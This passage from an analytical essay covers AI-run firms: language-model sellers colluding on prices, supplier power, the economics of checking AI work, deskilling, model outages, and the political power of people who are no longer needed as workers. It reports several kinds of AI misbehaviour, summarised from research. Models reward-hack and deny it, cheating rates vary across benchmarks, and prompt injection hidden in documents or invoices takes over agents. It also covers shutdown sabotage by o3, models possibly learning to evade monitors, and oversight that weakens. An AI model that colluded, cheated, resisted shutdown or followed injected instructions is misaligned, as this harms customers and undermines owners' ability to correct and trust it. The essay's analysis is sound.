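*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in almost the same market. Each model saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should go easy on its competitor, and the two sellers could not communicate. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 periods. The original experiment used GPT-4, and an updated version of the paper finds the same with the much newer GPT-5.2.

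Small differences in the wording of the sellers' instructions had a large effect on prices. Sellers whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned close to monopoly profits and charged more than sellers whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Their notes also more often mentioned avoiding price wars. To check whether the notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged substantially more. Notes about undercutting had the opposite effect.

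A shopkeeper could set this up without meaning any harm. When asked, ChatGPT said it wouldn't collude, but that assurance is little use if a model avoids price wars without classifying that as collusion. More capable models may not help either. Fish and colleagues cite research in which more cognitively skilled human managers preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled ones overestimated what they would gain by undercutting.

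AI sellers can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to make, and they divided the market between them. Two bookkeeping firms might do this by leaving payroll to one and tax returns to the other. Clients would then have only one firm to choose from for each job, even though both were in business. AI sellers that can message each other may also agree on prices, as some tried to do in Andon Labs' vending simulation.

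### Whether this would survive in a real market

Real competitors differ more than two copies of the same program. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one told to favour immediate profit | 10% |
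| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Based on these figures, an industry with five or more independent sellers faces little risk. Differences in model size did not protect customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

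In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) chose a market in which collusion should be harder. The products were identical, so the cheapest seller took every customer. They tested seven conventional pricing programs in all 28 pairings, and prices ended up near cost in 25 of them. Most of these programs react to past profits without estimating how a price will change the rival's behaviour, the step that made collusion possible for Q-learning.

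Language models did not always lower their prices. Models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary and revised their pricing every 25 periods cut prices towards cost as they competed. An owner might choose the second setup just because it needs fewer calls to the model, and customers would benefit even though that wasn't the aim. Differences between sellers don't always restore competition. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two types, one seller often held a very high price while the other learned to charge slightly less, and both stayed above cost.

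There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues report that a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. If the algorithms had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station should have gained even when it was the only one using an algorithm, so the result looks more like weaker competition. Fish and colleagues also cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have been doing well for other reasons.

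New competitors can also bring prices down. When Calvano and colleagues had an extra seller enter and leave the market at random, profits fell to less than 60% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. High prices didn't attract newcomers in these simulations, but they could in a real market. If AI-run bookkeeping firms charge $1,200 for work that costs them $600, somebody else can rent the same model and charge $900. New competition is probably the best protection customers have, but it works only if newcomers can get the model on similar terms. The experiments also hold costs steady. In practice, when a rival cuts its price, a seller often can't tell whether the rival has started a price war or found a cheaper supplier, which makes it harder to know when to retaliate.

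I therefore expect trouble mainly in small markets, such as a town with two or three suppliers or the market for a specialised product. More markets could be affected if AI-run firms became more alike. Firms that rent the same model from the same company, with the same data and default instructions, would resemble the pair that raised prices by 22% more than the mixed pairs.

### Who keeps the profit when everyone rents the same model

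Whatever the bookkeeping firms charge, the company that supplies their AI may end up with most of the money. An AI-run firm spends $200 per client on compute and $400 on everything else, while a human firm's costs come to $1,800. AI therefore saves $1,200 per client. If $200 is what the compute really costs to supply, and human firms could still return, the saving would be divided like this:

| AI suppliers | Bookkeeping firms | Price per client | Who gets most of the saving |
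|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Compete | About $600 | Clients |
| Compete | Keep prices high | Up to about $1,800 | Owners of the bookkeeping firms |
| Only one | Compete | Up to about $1,800 | The AI supplier |
| Only one | Keep prices high | Up to about $1,800 | The supplier and the firms, depending on who bargains better |

In the third row, the supplier can raise its charge from $200 to almost $1,400 before a firm would do better to hire people. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, call this limit the adoption frontier and show that a monopoly supplier will typically raise its price to that limit.

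The limit on the supplier's price changes as AI spreads. If laid-off bookkeepers become willing to work for $40,000 instead of $60,000, a human firm's costs fall to $1,300 per client, and the most the supplier can charge falls to $900. Lower wages protect the clients for a while, but the bookkeepers earn less. Once few people still know the trade, hiring them is no longer a realistic threat. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country that loses skills that are costly to rebuild will have less power to bargain over the price of AI.

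Several factors favour having few suppliers. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it. If a model costs $1 billion a year to develop, that is $100 per customer with ten million customers but $1,000 with one million, so the largest supplier can charge the least. Established companies also control much of the data that AI needs, as well as the phones, office software and online platforms through which it reaches customers. Athey and Scott Morton describe Nvidia as dominant in advanced chips and point out that many applications depend on a few underlying models. One bottleneck is enough to keep prices high, so competition between model companies won't make AI cheap if they all have to buy chips from the same supplier.

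A supplier could also enter its customers' business. Suppose it charges bookkeeping firms $800 per client for AI that costs it $200, and the firms have another $400 in costs, for a total of $1,200. If the supplier opens its own bookkeeping service with the same $400 in other costs, it can charge $1,100 and make $500 per client. Its customers would lose money at that price and go out of business.

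Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what suppliers can charge. Suppose an open model needs the same $200 of compute but makes mistakes that cost $150 per client to fix, and switching to it costs another $50. No supplier could then charge much more than $400. This limit is strongest when open models are nearly as good as the best ones and firms can switch easily. It doesn't keep chip prices down, because open models need chips too. Athey and Scott Morton mention the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of how hard it is to stop others from catching up. They add that small countries may have fewer suppliers to choose from, since not every company will adapt its product for them.

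If suppliers competed hard, the price of machine intelligence could fall close to zero. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that the firms using it might not profit either, because their rivals would have it too. Profit might instead come from whatever was still scarce, such as private data or expertise that AI systems couldn't access. If a few suppliers controlled the market, firms using AI would pay more and earn less. The worst-placed firms would be those that buy from a powerful supplier and sell to customers whose own AI agents constantly search for a better price.

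### What expensive AI does to a country

Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports all its AI from one foreign company. The company can charge a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for each firm. A usage fee raises the cost of everything that AI-run firms make. An access fee reduces the number of firms, because each one must earn enough to cover it:

Number of firms = (customers' spending × share left after running costs) / fixed costs per firm

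If the access fee doubles a firm's fixed costs, the same spending supports half as many firms. Customers lose variety, which the model counts as a real loss. The effect on the country's welfare is the product of three ratios:

Welfare with AI / welfare without it = (old unit cost / new unit cost)^a × (F / (F + f))^(a/(s−1)) × (new income / old income)

Here a is the share of income that people spend on the industry, F is a firm's other fixed costs, f is the access fee, and s measures how readily customers switch between firms. Suppose a is one half, s is 3, and AI cuts unit costs by 29%. With no access fee and no change in income, people are about 19% better off. If the access fee equals a firm's other fixed costs, the loss of variety multiplies welfare by 0.84. Since 1.19 × 0.84 is almost exactly 1, this cancels the gain. The fees also leave the country, so income is likely to fall, and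 the country could end up worse off than before it had AI.

When AI becomes more expensive, workers who lost their jobs to it can end up paying more for services without being rehired. A bookkeeping firm that pays $500 per client for AI instead of $200 still saves money by not employing bookkeepers, so it raises its price and hires nobody. A former bookkeeper who now runs a shop has lost her old wage and also pays more to have her accounts done. Capping one of the fees wouldn't necessarily help, because the supplier could raise the other.

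These results depend on a single supplier whose profits go abroad. They fit a small country without an AI industry much better than they fit the United States, where some of the profit would come back as taxes, wages and dividends. Athey and Scott Morton think the model may still be a useful approximation when a country's own AI companies earn the profits but few of its people share in them.

Suppliers might not charge the most profitable price. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate what an AI company should charge if it cares about more than profit. A company that values general welfare should price close to cost, because the gains in efficiency outweigh the harm from greater inequality. One that mainly wants to avoid disrupting jobs should at first charge more than the most profitable price, especially if its AI might replace low-paid workers. This result is compatible with the double harm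 in Athey and Scott Morton's model if timing matters, since a high price can delay automation but does little for people who have already lost their jobs.

### When other AI-run firms are the better customers

Besides paying high prices, customers can lose out when a firm prefers to sell to somebody else. Suppose an AI-run chip designer would pay $500 for the compute that a bookkeeping firm needs to serve one client. A data centre won't sell that compute to the bookkeeping firm for $200, so the firm's costs, including $400 for everything else, rise to $900 per client. A baker who can afford $2,000 pays more but still gets her accounts done. If the designer would pay $2,000 for the compute, the bookkeeping firm's costs rise to $2,400 and the baker goes without. This can happen without the data centre breaking the law or wanting to harm bakers.

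Such a shortage could be temporary. At $2,000, somebody has a strong reason to build another data centre, and the extra supply brings the price back down. The shortage lasts only if something hard to expand, such as land or energy, limits supply.

It also matters what the designer wants the compute for. If its chips end up in hospitals, the baker has lost out to patients, so the final customers are still people. Most trade between firms today ultimately serves people in this way. Chatterji and colleagues consider the possibility that demand shifts towards whatever a population of AI systems "wants", either for its own sake or to carry out tasks for people. Demand of the first kind could become large only if AI systems controlled their own money, or if owners let them reinvest everything, as in Kulveit's example of the foundation. Otherwise the competing customers are other people, mostly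 rich ones with very large projects.

A shrinking share of the economy would not by itself make people less profitable to sell to, because the formula for the number of firms depends on how much they spend, not on their share of total spending. If people spend $30 million a year on a product and a third of that is left after running costs, the market can support 20 firms with fixed costs of $500,000 each, whether that $30 million is half of the economy or a millionth of it.

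Richer AI-run firms elsewhere could bid up the price of the sites, power connections and equipment that sellers need. If each seller's fixed costs rose to $5 million, the same $30 million would support only two firms. People could still buy the product, but two sellers learn to keep prices high more easily than a larger group does.

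## Whether people could still direct or replace AI-run production

If two AI-run sellers keep prices high, their owners could tell them to stop, or human producers could return and undercut them. But the owners would need real control over firms they don't run, and the producers would need skills, suppliers and clients they may have lost by then.

### Owners who don't run their firms

Shareholders have faced a version of the control problem for about a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest US companies outside finance. Managers who owned few of the shares controlled 44% of the companies, and those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. Shares were spread among so many people that hardly any of them had a reason to supervise the managers. If better supervision added $1 million to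 a company's value, someone with 0.01% of the shares would gain $100, which would barely pay for a morning spent reading the accounts.

The companies still paid dividends, though, and owners restrained managers by hiring auditors, tying pay to the share price and electing boards that could dismiss the chief executive. An owner can control a business she doesn't understand as long as she can tell good results from bad ones and put someone else in charge.

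Some of these methods would stop working with an AI system, which has no career to lose and no use for share options, but others would work better. Owners can read every message the system has sent, test it in a simulated year before they deploy it, and rerun a decision to find out what would have changed it. The boards in Critch's story could have done all this, but they checked less and less often because checking slowed them down.

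### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the same pressure will affect the whole economy. AI makes work cheaper every year, but checking it still takes the time of experienced people. Their model compares two costs for each task:

Cost of doing the task with AI = i / K

Cost of checking the result = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, K is the available compute and the knowledge that AI can draw on, w is an expert's wage, S is her experience, and t is the time before a mistake would come to light. A long t makes checking expensive because whoever approves the work stays responsible for it during that time.

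A firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than paying a person to do it, and checks the result if checking costs less than its budget for checking. Suppose the wage w is $60,000 a year, the expert's experience S is 60, and the budget is $1,000 per task. Checking a payroll entry costs $83 if mistakes appear after a month, and checking a depreciation figure costs $750 if they appear after nine months. Checking tax advice that an inspector may reject after three years costs $3,000, so the firm checks everything except the tax advice. If the expert had half as much experience, every check would cost twice as much, and the firm would also stop checking depreciation figures.

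Catalini and colleagues call unchecked work that fails to do what people wanted a "Trojan Horse", because it looks like real output until the mistake appears. Its volume is:

Bad unchecked work = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

If a firm uses 1,000 AI bookkeepers (the amount of AI labour, L), has enough staff to check 70% of their work (the share people can check, s), and the AI's alignment is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 (τ), the bad work that goes unchecked equals the output of 30 bookkeepers. If the firm expands to 10,000 copies without hiring more checkers, s falls to 7% and the bad unchecked work rises to the output of 930 bookkeepers.

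A firm might leave an AI system's work unchecked because other people bear much of the damage from mistakes. Suppose a $100 check would prevent $300 of expected harm, but three-quarters of that harm would fall on clients and the tax authority. Checking would save the firm only $75, so it skips the check. A rival that pays for the check has higher costs and may lose business.

In the model, alignment also decays when people stop checking. It settles at:

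τ = T / (T + η × gap)

T is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI, the gap is how far AI's abilities exceed what people have the resources to check, and η is how fast unchecked systems drift. With a gap of 0.4 and η set to 1, alignment settles at 0.56 if people spend half their time steering and checking AI, and at 0.2 if they spend a tenth. If nobody checks anything, alignment falls to zero, however well aligned the system was at the start.

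That last result is hard to believe as a general rule. An AI model whose weights nobody changes doesn't become less aligned just because nobody monitors it. It could fail in new circumstances, or developers could train its successor on bad work that nobody checked, but Catalini and colleagues assume a rate of drift rather than measure it. The argument about costs is more convincing and doesn't depend on drift. In the example of the expanding firm, alignment stayed at 0.9 throughout.

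Catalini and colleagues describe three forces that could keep people in control:

- Observability means tools that turn an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can judge quickly, along with records that nobody can alter. Matching the books to bank data every night would reveal many mistakes within a day instead of a month. It would do nothing to speed up the tax inspector.
- Accelerated mastery means using AI to give people realistic practice, so that they gain experience faster than they would at work.
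- Graceful degradation means designing AI systems that become more cautious when nobody is supervising them. This can be expensive, as Astra showed in Andon's trial when it turned away paying customers.

They also accept that some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, a computer can check a long mathematical proof in a suitable format, even if no person could have found it. Contrary to Restrepo, they conclude that people will be missed, because adding compute without people to check the work adds waste as well as output.

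### How reliably AI agents follow instructions

Owners need to check AI systems more if the systems often go wrong, and especially if they often hide it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, described leading models that exploited bugs in scoring programs instead of doing the task. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. An owner therefore can't find out whether an AI manager cheats just by asking it.

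In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for some of the newest models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants the cheating rate very close to zero because agents get so many chances to cheat in ordinary work. If an AI bookkeeper had ten such chances on each of 250 working days, a rate of 0.8% would mean 20 dishonest acts a year, and 4.1% would mean about 100. Nobody knows how many chances real bookkeeping offers. The severity of each act also matters, since an owner might tolerate 20 small lapses a year but not one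 large fraud.

The numbers also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, gives Opus 5.5 an 11% chance of cheating, the lowest of any model. The next lowest is 39%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models are at 75% or more, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's makers, says his team first noticed the problem in freelance projects, where an agent might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator. He also warns that training can teach models to evade their monitors. A falling rate could mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

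An honest agent can still be tricked into following an attacker's instructions. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers hid instructions in material the agent had to read, such as a document or web page. Within 15 attempts, they took control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and of an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. A supplier could try the same attack on an AI-run firm by hiding instructions to overpay in an invoice.

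Owners also need to be able to switch a system off. Catalini and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever resisted. These models date from 2025. The researchers who ran the tests attributed the sabotage to training that rewards finishing the task rather than to a wish to survive.

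### Letting AI do the checking

Catalini and colleagues call it tempting but dangerous to have AI check AI's work. AI that can do the work cheaply can probably check it cheaply too, but a checker that resembles the worker will tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose an AI-run firm keeps 1,000 sets of accounts and gets 40 wrong. A checker that catches 90% of mistakes, whatever their cause, leaves 4 wrong. But if 30 of the 40 come from a misreading of the tax code that the checker shares, it misses all 30 and catches 9 of the other 10. That leaves 31 wrong, while the owner sees nine corrections and thinks the system is working.

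Catalini and colleagues assume that such shared mistakes make drift much worse, but don't estimate how common the mistakes are. An owner can reduce the problem by buying the checker from a different developer. She can also plant errors in the accounts and count how many the checker finds.

People can check a sample instead of everything. If 31 of 1,000 accounts are wrong, an accountant who examines 50 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 31, and can then look for the cause. Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If only one account conceals a fraud, she has a 5% chance of picking it.

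A well-aligned checker would therefore save a great deal of human work, and this is the best reply to Catalini and colleagues. But people who can recognise a bad set of accounts would still have to plant realistic errors and, when two AI systems disagree, decide which is right.

Human judgement can also make the result worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that looked only at those scores would have reason to stop consulting doctors on diagnoses. If the AI later failed on a case unlike those in the trial, the doctors might be too out of practice to diagnose it themselves.

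### What happens to skills that people stop using

Much of the debate about lost skills began with a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to Sánchez's summary, 19 doctors in Poland looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 1,443 examinations without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients examined before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those examined afterwards.

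AI may not explain the whole fall. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier.

A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

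| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' results could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

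The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning in the first place. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the others in an exam without it. A second group, whose AI tutor encouraged them to work through the problem, did 127% better in practice and no worse in the exam.

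*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports similar harm in experiments with 1,222 people. In one experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 and others solved them without it, then everyone did three more alone. Those who had used GPT-5 got fewer right and skipped almost twice as many, according to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*. In a follow-up experiment, the loss was largest among the 61% of AI users who mostly asked for answers. Participants practiced for only a few minutes, so the results provide little evidence about careers.

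Results for adults learning at work vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two studies. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In the other, access to an AI assistant raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who used AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the people who did better may have been keener to learn anyway.

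People who check AI's work need to keep their skills too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses research in which people judged claims more accurately with AI's help but got no better at judging them alone.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of the US doctors questioned said they feared losing skills by relying on AI. Their fear is not evidence that they have lost any. None of these studies tests the effect of stopping the work altogether, as the bookkeepers did. The Polish and Norwegian doctors were still examining patients every week.

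### Why human producers might not come back

Retired experts can relearn a trade, but somebody also has to train their successors. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of junior jobs the "Missing Junior Loop", because beginners used to learn by doing the routine work that AI now does. In their model, a profession's experience settles at:

S = (work + practice) / d

Work is the share of people's time spent on routine tasks, practice is the share spent on simulated ones, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If d is 10% a year and work falls from 0.5 to 0.1, experience eventually falls from 5 to 1, with half of the drop in about the first seven years. If people also spent 0.3 of their time on practice, experience would fall only to 4. But practice can only teach people what the profession already knows, and AI can also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

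Experts speed up their own replacement when they correct AI systems' mistakes. A bookkeeper's correction, for example, becomes training data that helps the system work without her next time. She could refuse, but the firm would pay another bookkeeper to make the corrections.

Suppliers disappear as well. If 2,500 bookkeepers each pay $1,000 a year for software, they support a business with $2.5 million in revenue. The 75 left in year 8 pay a total of $75,000, which might not cover one programmer's salary. Insurers and examiners would have the same problem.

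Even with willing workers and working software, a human firm might not be worth opening. Suppose the AI-run firms raise their price from $1,200 to $2,300, and an investor considers starting a human firm that would charge 400 clients the old price of $2,000. Training ten bookkeepers would cost $400,000, and an annual profit of $200 per client would take five years to recover that. Each client would also spend $300 moving records, which would cancel the first year's savings. And since the AI-run firms spend only $600 per client, they could cut their price to $1,200 when the human firm opened and raise it again after it closed. An investor who expects this won't fund the firm, so the AI-run firms can keep charging $2,300.

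A new AI-run firm could enter much more easily, so being locked in to AI doesn't mean being locked in to one seller.

### Outages and the withdrawal of two models

When computers fail, only some organisations can quickly fall back on older methods. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines had no such fallback for working out which crews could fly which planes, and cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps for much of a day. Many users did not know that these services depended on Amazon.

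Customers lost access to leading AI models for longer in June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was testing Fable 5 about once a minute, got an error at 9:59 pm with an instruction to use the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

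The suspension was an inconvenience for most customers. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, so few firms could have come to depend on it. But a writer at ServeTheHome had to stop a development project because Opus was much less accurate on that work. Companies that had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their software also lost time, and more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

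The episode is also evidence that people can still control AI. A government took two of the world's most capable models out of service in under five hours, and neither the company nor the models prevented it. This caused little disruption because customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, other companies' models and their own skills. The 19-day ban would have been much harder to sustain if Fable 5 had been running payrolls for three years.

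A supplier can also make its product worse without withdrawing it. AI Central reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave weaker answers, without saying so, when it detected that a customer was doing certain kinds of AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers found it within hours, and Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make such restrictions visible. Those developers could recognise a weak answer and had somewhere else to complain, but a baker who relies on AI for her accounts and can't read them herself might never notice that the service had got worse.

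### When dependence reduces autonomy

Depending on other people's work usually gives people more control over their lives. A baker who pays a bookkeeper has her evenings free, and few people feel unfree because they can't generate their own electricity. When most of Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, engineers restored nearly all of it by the next morning. Households have little alternative to the grid, but regulators limit what its operators can charge and when they can cut someone off, so the operators' power over their customers isn't arbitrary in Pettit's terms.

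Importing food can be safe even without that kind of control over the supplier, as long as the importer can buy from someone else. In 2022 Malaysia, which supplied about a third of Singapore's chicken, banned chicken exports. Singaporeans bought frozen chicken from Brazil, and within weeks their government had approved imports from Indonesia.

Europe's dependence on Russian gas was more costly. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and cut deliveries sharply in 2022, when the wholesale price briefly rose to more than ten times its usual level. European countries reduced Russia's share to about 15% by 2023, mainly by buying elsewhere and using less. The pipelines and terminals for alternative supplies took time to build, and in the meantime Russia's decisions affected what Europeans paid to heat their homes.

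Dependence reduces autonomy when a supplier can cut people off or worsen their terms at will, and they can't replace it before they are in serious trouble. In year 8 of the bookkeeping example, training enough people takes more than two years, but tax returns are due within months. If several AI-run firms used different models and kept records that were easy to move, the baker would be about as free as a Singaporean buying chicken. If all the firms rented one model, she would depend on its developer even if she never dealt with it. That would be more like depending on the grid only if there were an enforceable duty to keep serving her.

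Collective autonomy can suffer even when every customer is satisfied. A regulator that wanted to discipline the AI-run firms in year 8 could threaten to shut them down, as the US government did with Fable 5. But a shutdown would leave 97% of the country's businesses with nobody to keep their books, so the firms' owners would know that the regulator couldn't carry out the threat.

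## Whether people who are not needed as workers keep political power

The regulator in the bookkeeping country lost its power over the AI-run firms once it could no longer carry out any threat against them, and citizens could lose their power over the government for a similar reason. A government that needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has to worry about what they will do if it treats them badly. If AI-run firms paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing and fighting, people would have much less to withhold. They would still have the vote, but they might have few other ways to defend it.

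### Why governments have needed their citizens

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how this need produced rights. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers mainly wanted to win wars, which took soldiers, money and supplies. Their subjects resisted handing these over, so rulers bargained and conceded parliaments, courts and eventually votes. Rulers who could get an army some other way had less reason to bargain. Tilly had noted in 1985 that many newer states got their weapons and training from abroad, and that their armies grew powerful without making similar concessions to civilians.

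Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly to extend their argument from the economy to the state. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that harms the population too much risks losing their loyalty, and individual officers can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace officials with AI systems anyway, because the systems would cost less, wouldn't build up power of their own, and would be available to rival states. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write and explain the laws.

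If a government makes up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens could lose even more political power. They would rely on the government for their living, while its revenue would no longer depend on them.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another author of the paper, went further in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025. He expects citizens without jobs to become a liability. If a state payment is their only income, they have a strong reason to campaign for a bigger one for their own group, and the time to do it. Governments can tolerate protests now because most people have to go to work, but Duvenaud thinks they couldn't if 30% or 40% of the population were free to block roads. He is less afraid of one bad party than of competition between states, which he thinks would push any party to restrict its citizens. As a small present-day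 example, he mentions that the Canadian province of New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of fire risk but let industrial work there continue.

Being needed helps people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate. Duvenaud says "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," but slave owners needed their slaves, and life for slaves was very bad. The subjects Tilly describes could hide their grain or revolt, while a slave who stopped work could expect a whipping. So if human work ended, people would lose the most power in countries where workers can organise and strike, and much less where they already can't.

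*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies that earn their money from AI would no longer profit from investing in people. It compares this loss of incentives to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with poorer people and worse governments than their wealth would suggest. Even if parents always prefer a human teacher, for instance, a government that doesn't need educated workers has no financial reason to pay for the school.

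Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and needs workers to extract it, while AI keeps improving and could eventually do that work too. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The share can't be much of a warning by itself, since it is almost the same in Norway and Congo, which are governed very differently.

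### What oil has done to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He estimated that oil exports worth about 45% of GDP, as in Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, lowered a country's score five years later by about 1.5 points. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD club of rich countries, and how democratic the country had been before.

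Poor countries suffered most. Ross worked out what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began to sell $10 billion of oil a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

In rich democracies such as Norway, Britain and the United States, large discoveries had no visible effect.

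Ross also tested the idea that people demand a say when they pay taxes. Countries that got more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and adjusting for this shrank the effect of oil by 17%. This supports the idea but leaves most of the effect unexplained. Because the measure includes taxes on company profits, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would score high on this measure even if its citizens paid nothing, so we can't use his result to predict how such a state would behave.

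Comparing countries with one another may mislead, because oil-rich countries could be undemocratic for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that this amounts to assuming Venezuela would have developed like Denmark without oil. They think neighbouring Colombia is a better guide. Both Venezuela and Colombia were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917, and both became democracies around 1958. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, some from the early 19th century, and found that oil and minerals made no difference to democracy. The effect Ross found had also stopped being statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

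But Haber and Menaldo had to leave Saudi Arabia and Kuwait out of their country-by-country histories because both were already major producers when they became independent. The theory fits these two cases best. Haber and Menaldo still reached the same conclusion in a broader test covering 1961 to 2000.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data from a later version of that study and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often when only larger producers were counted as oil countries. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking control of oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil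 in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to rely on its revenue.

If that explanation is right, AI profits might do little harm to democracy in this way as long as private companies kept them, although very rich companies could still buy influence. The risk would grow once governments relied on the profits, for example to pay everyone an income.

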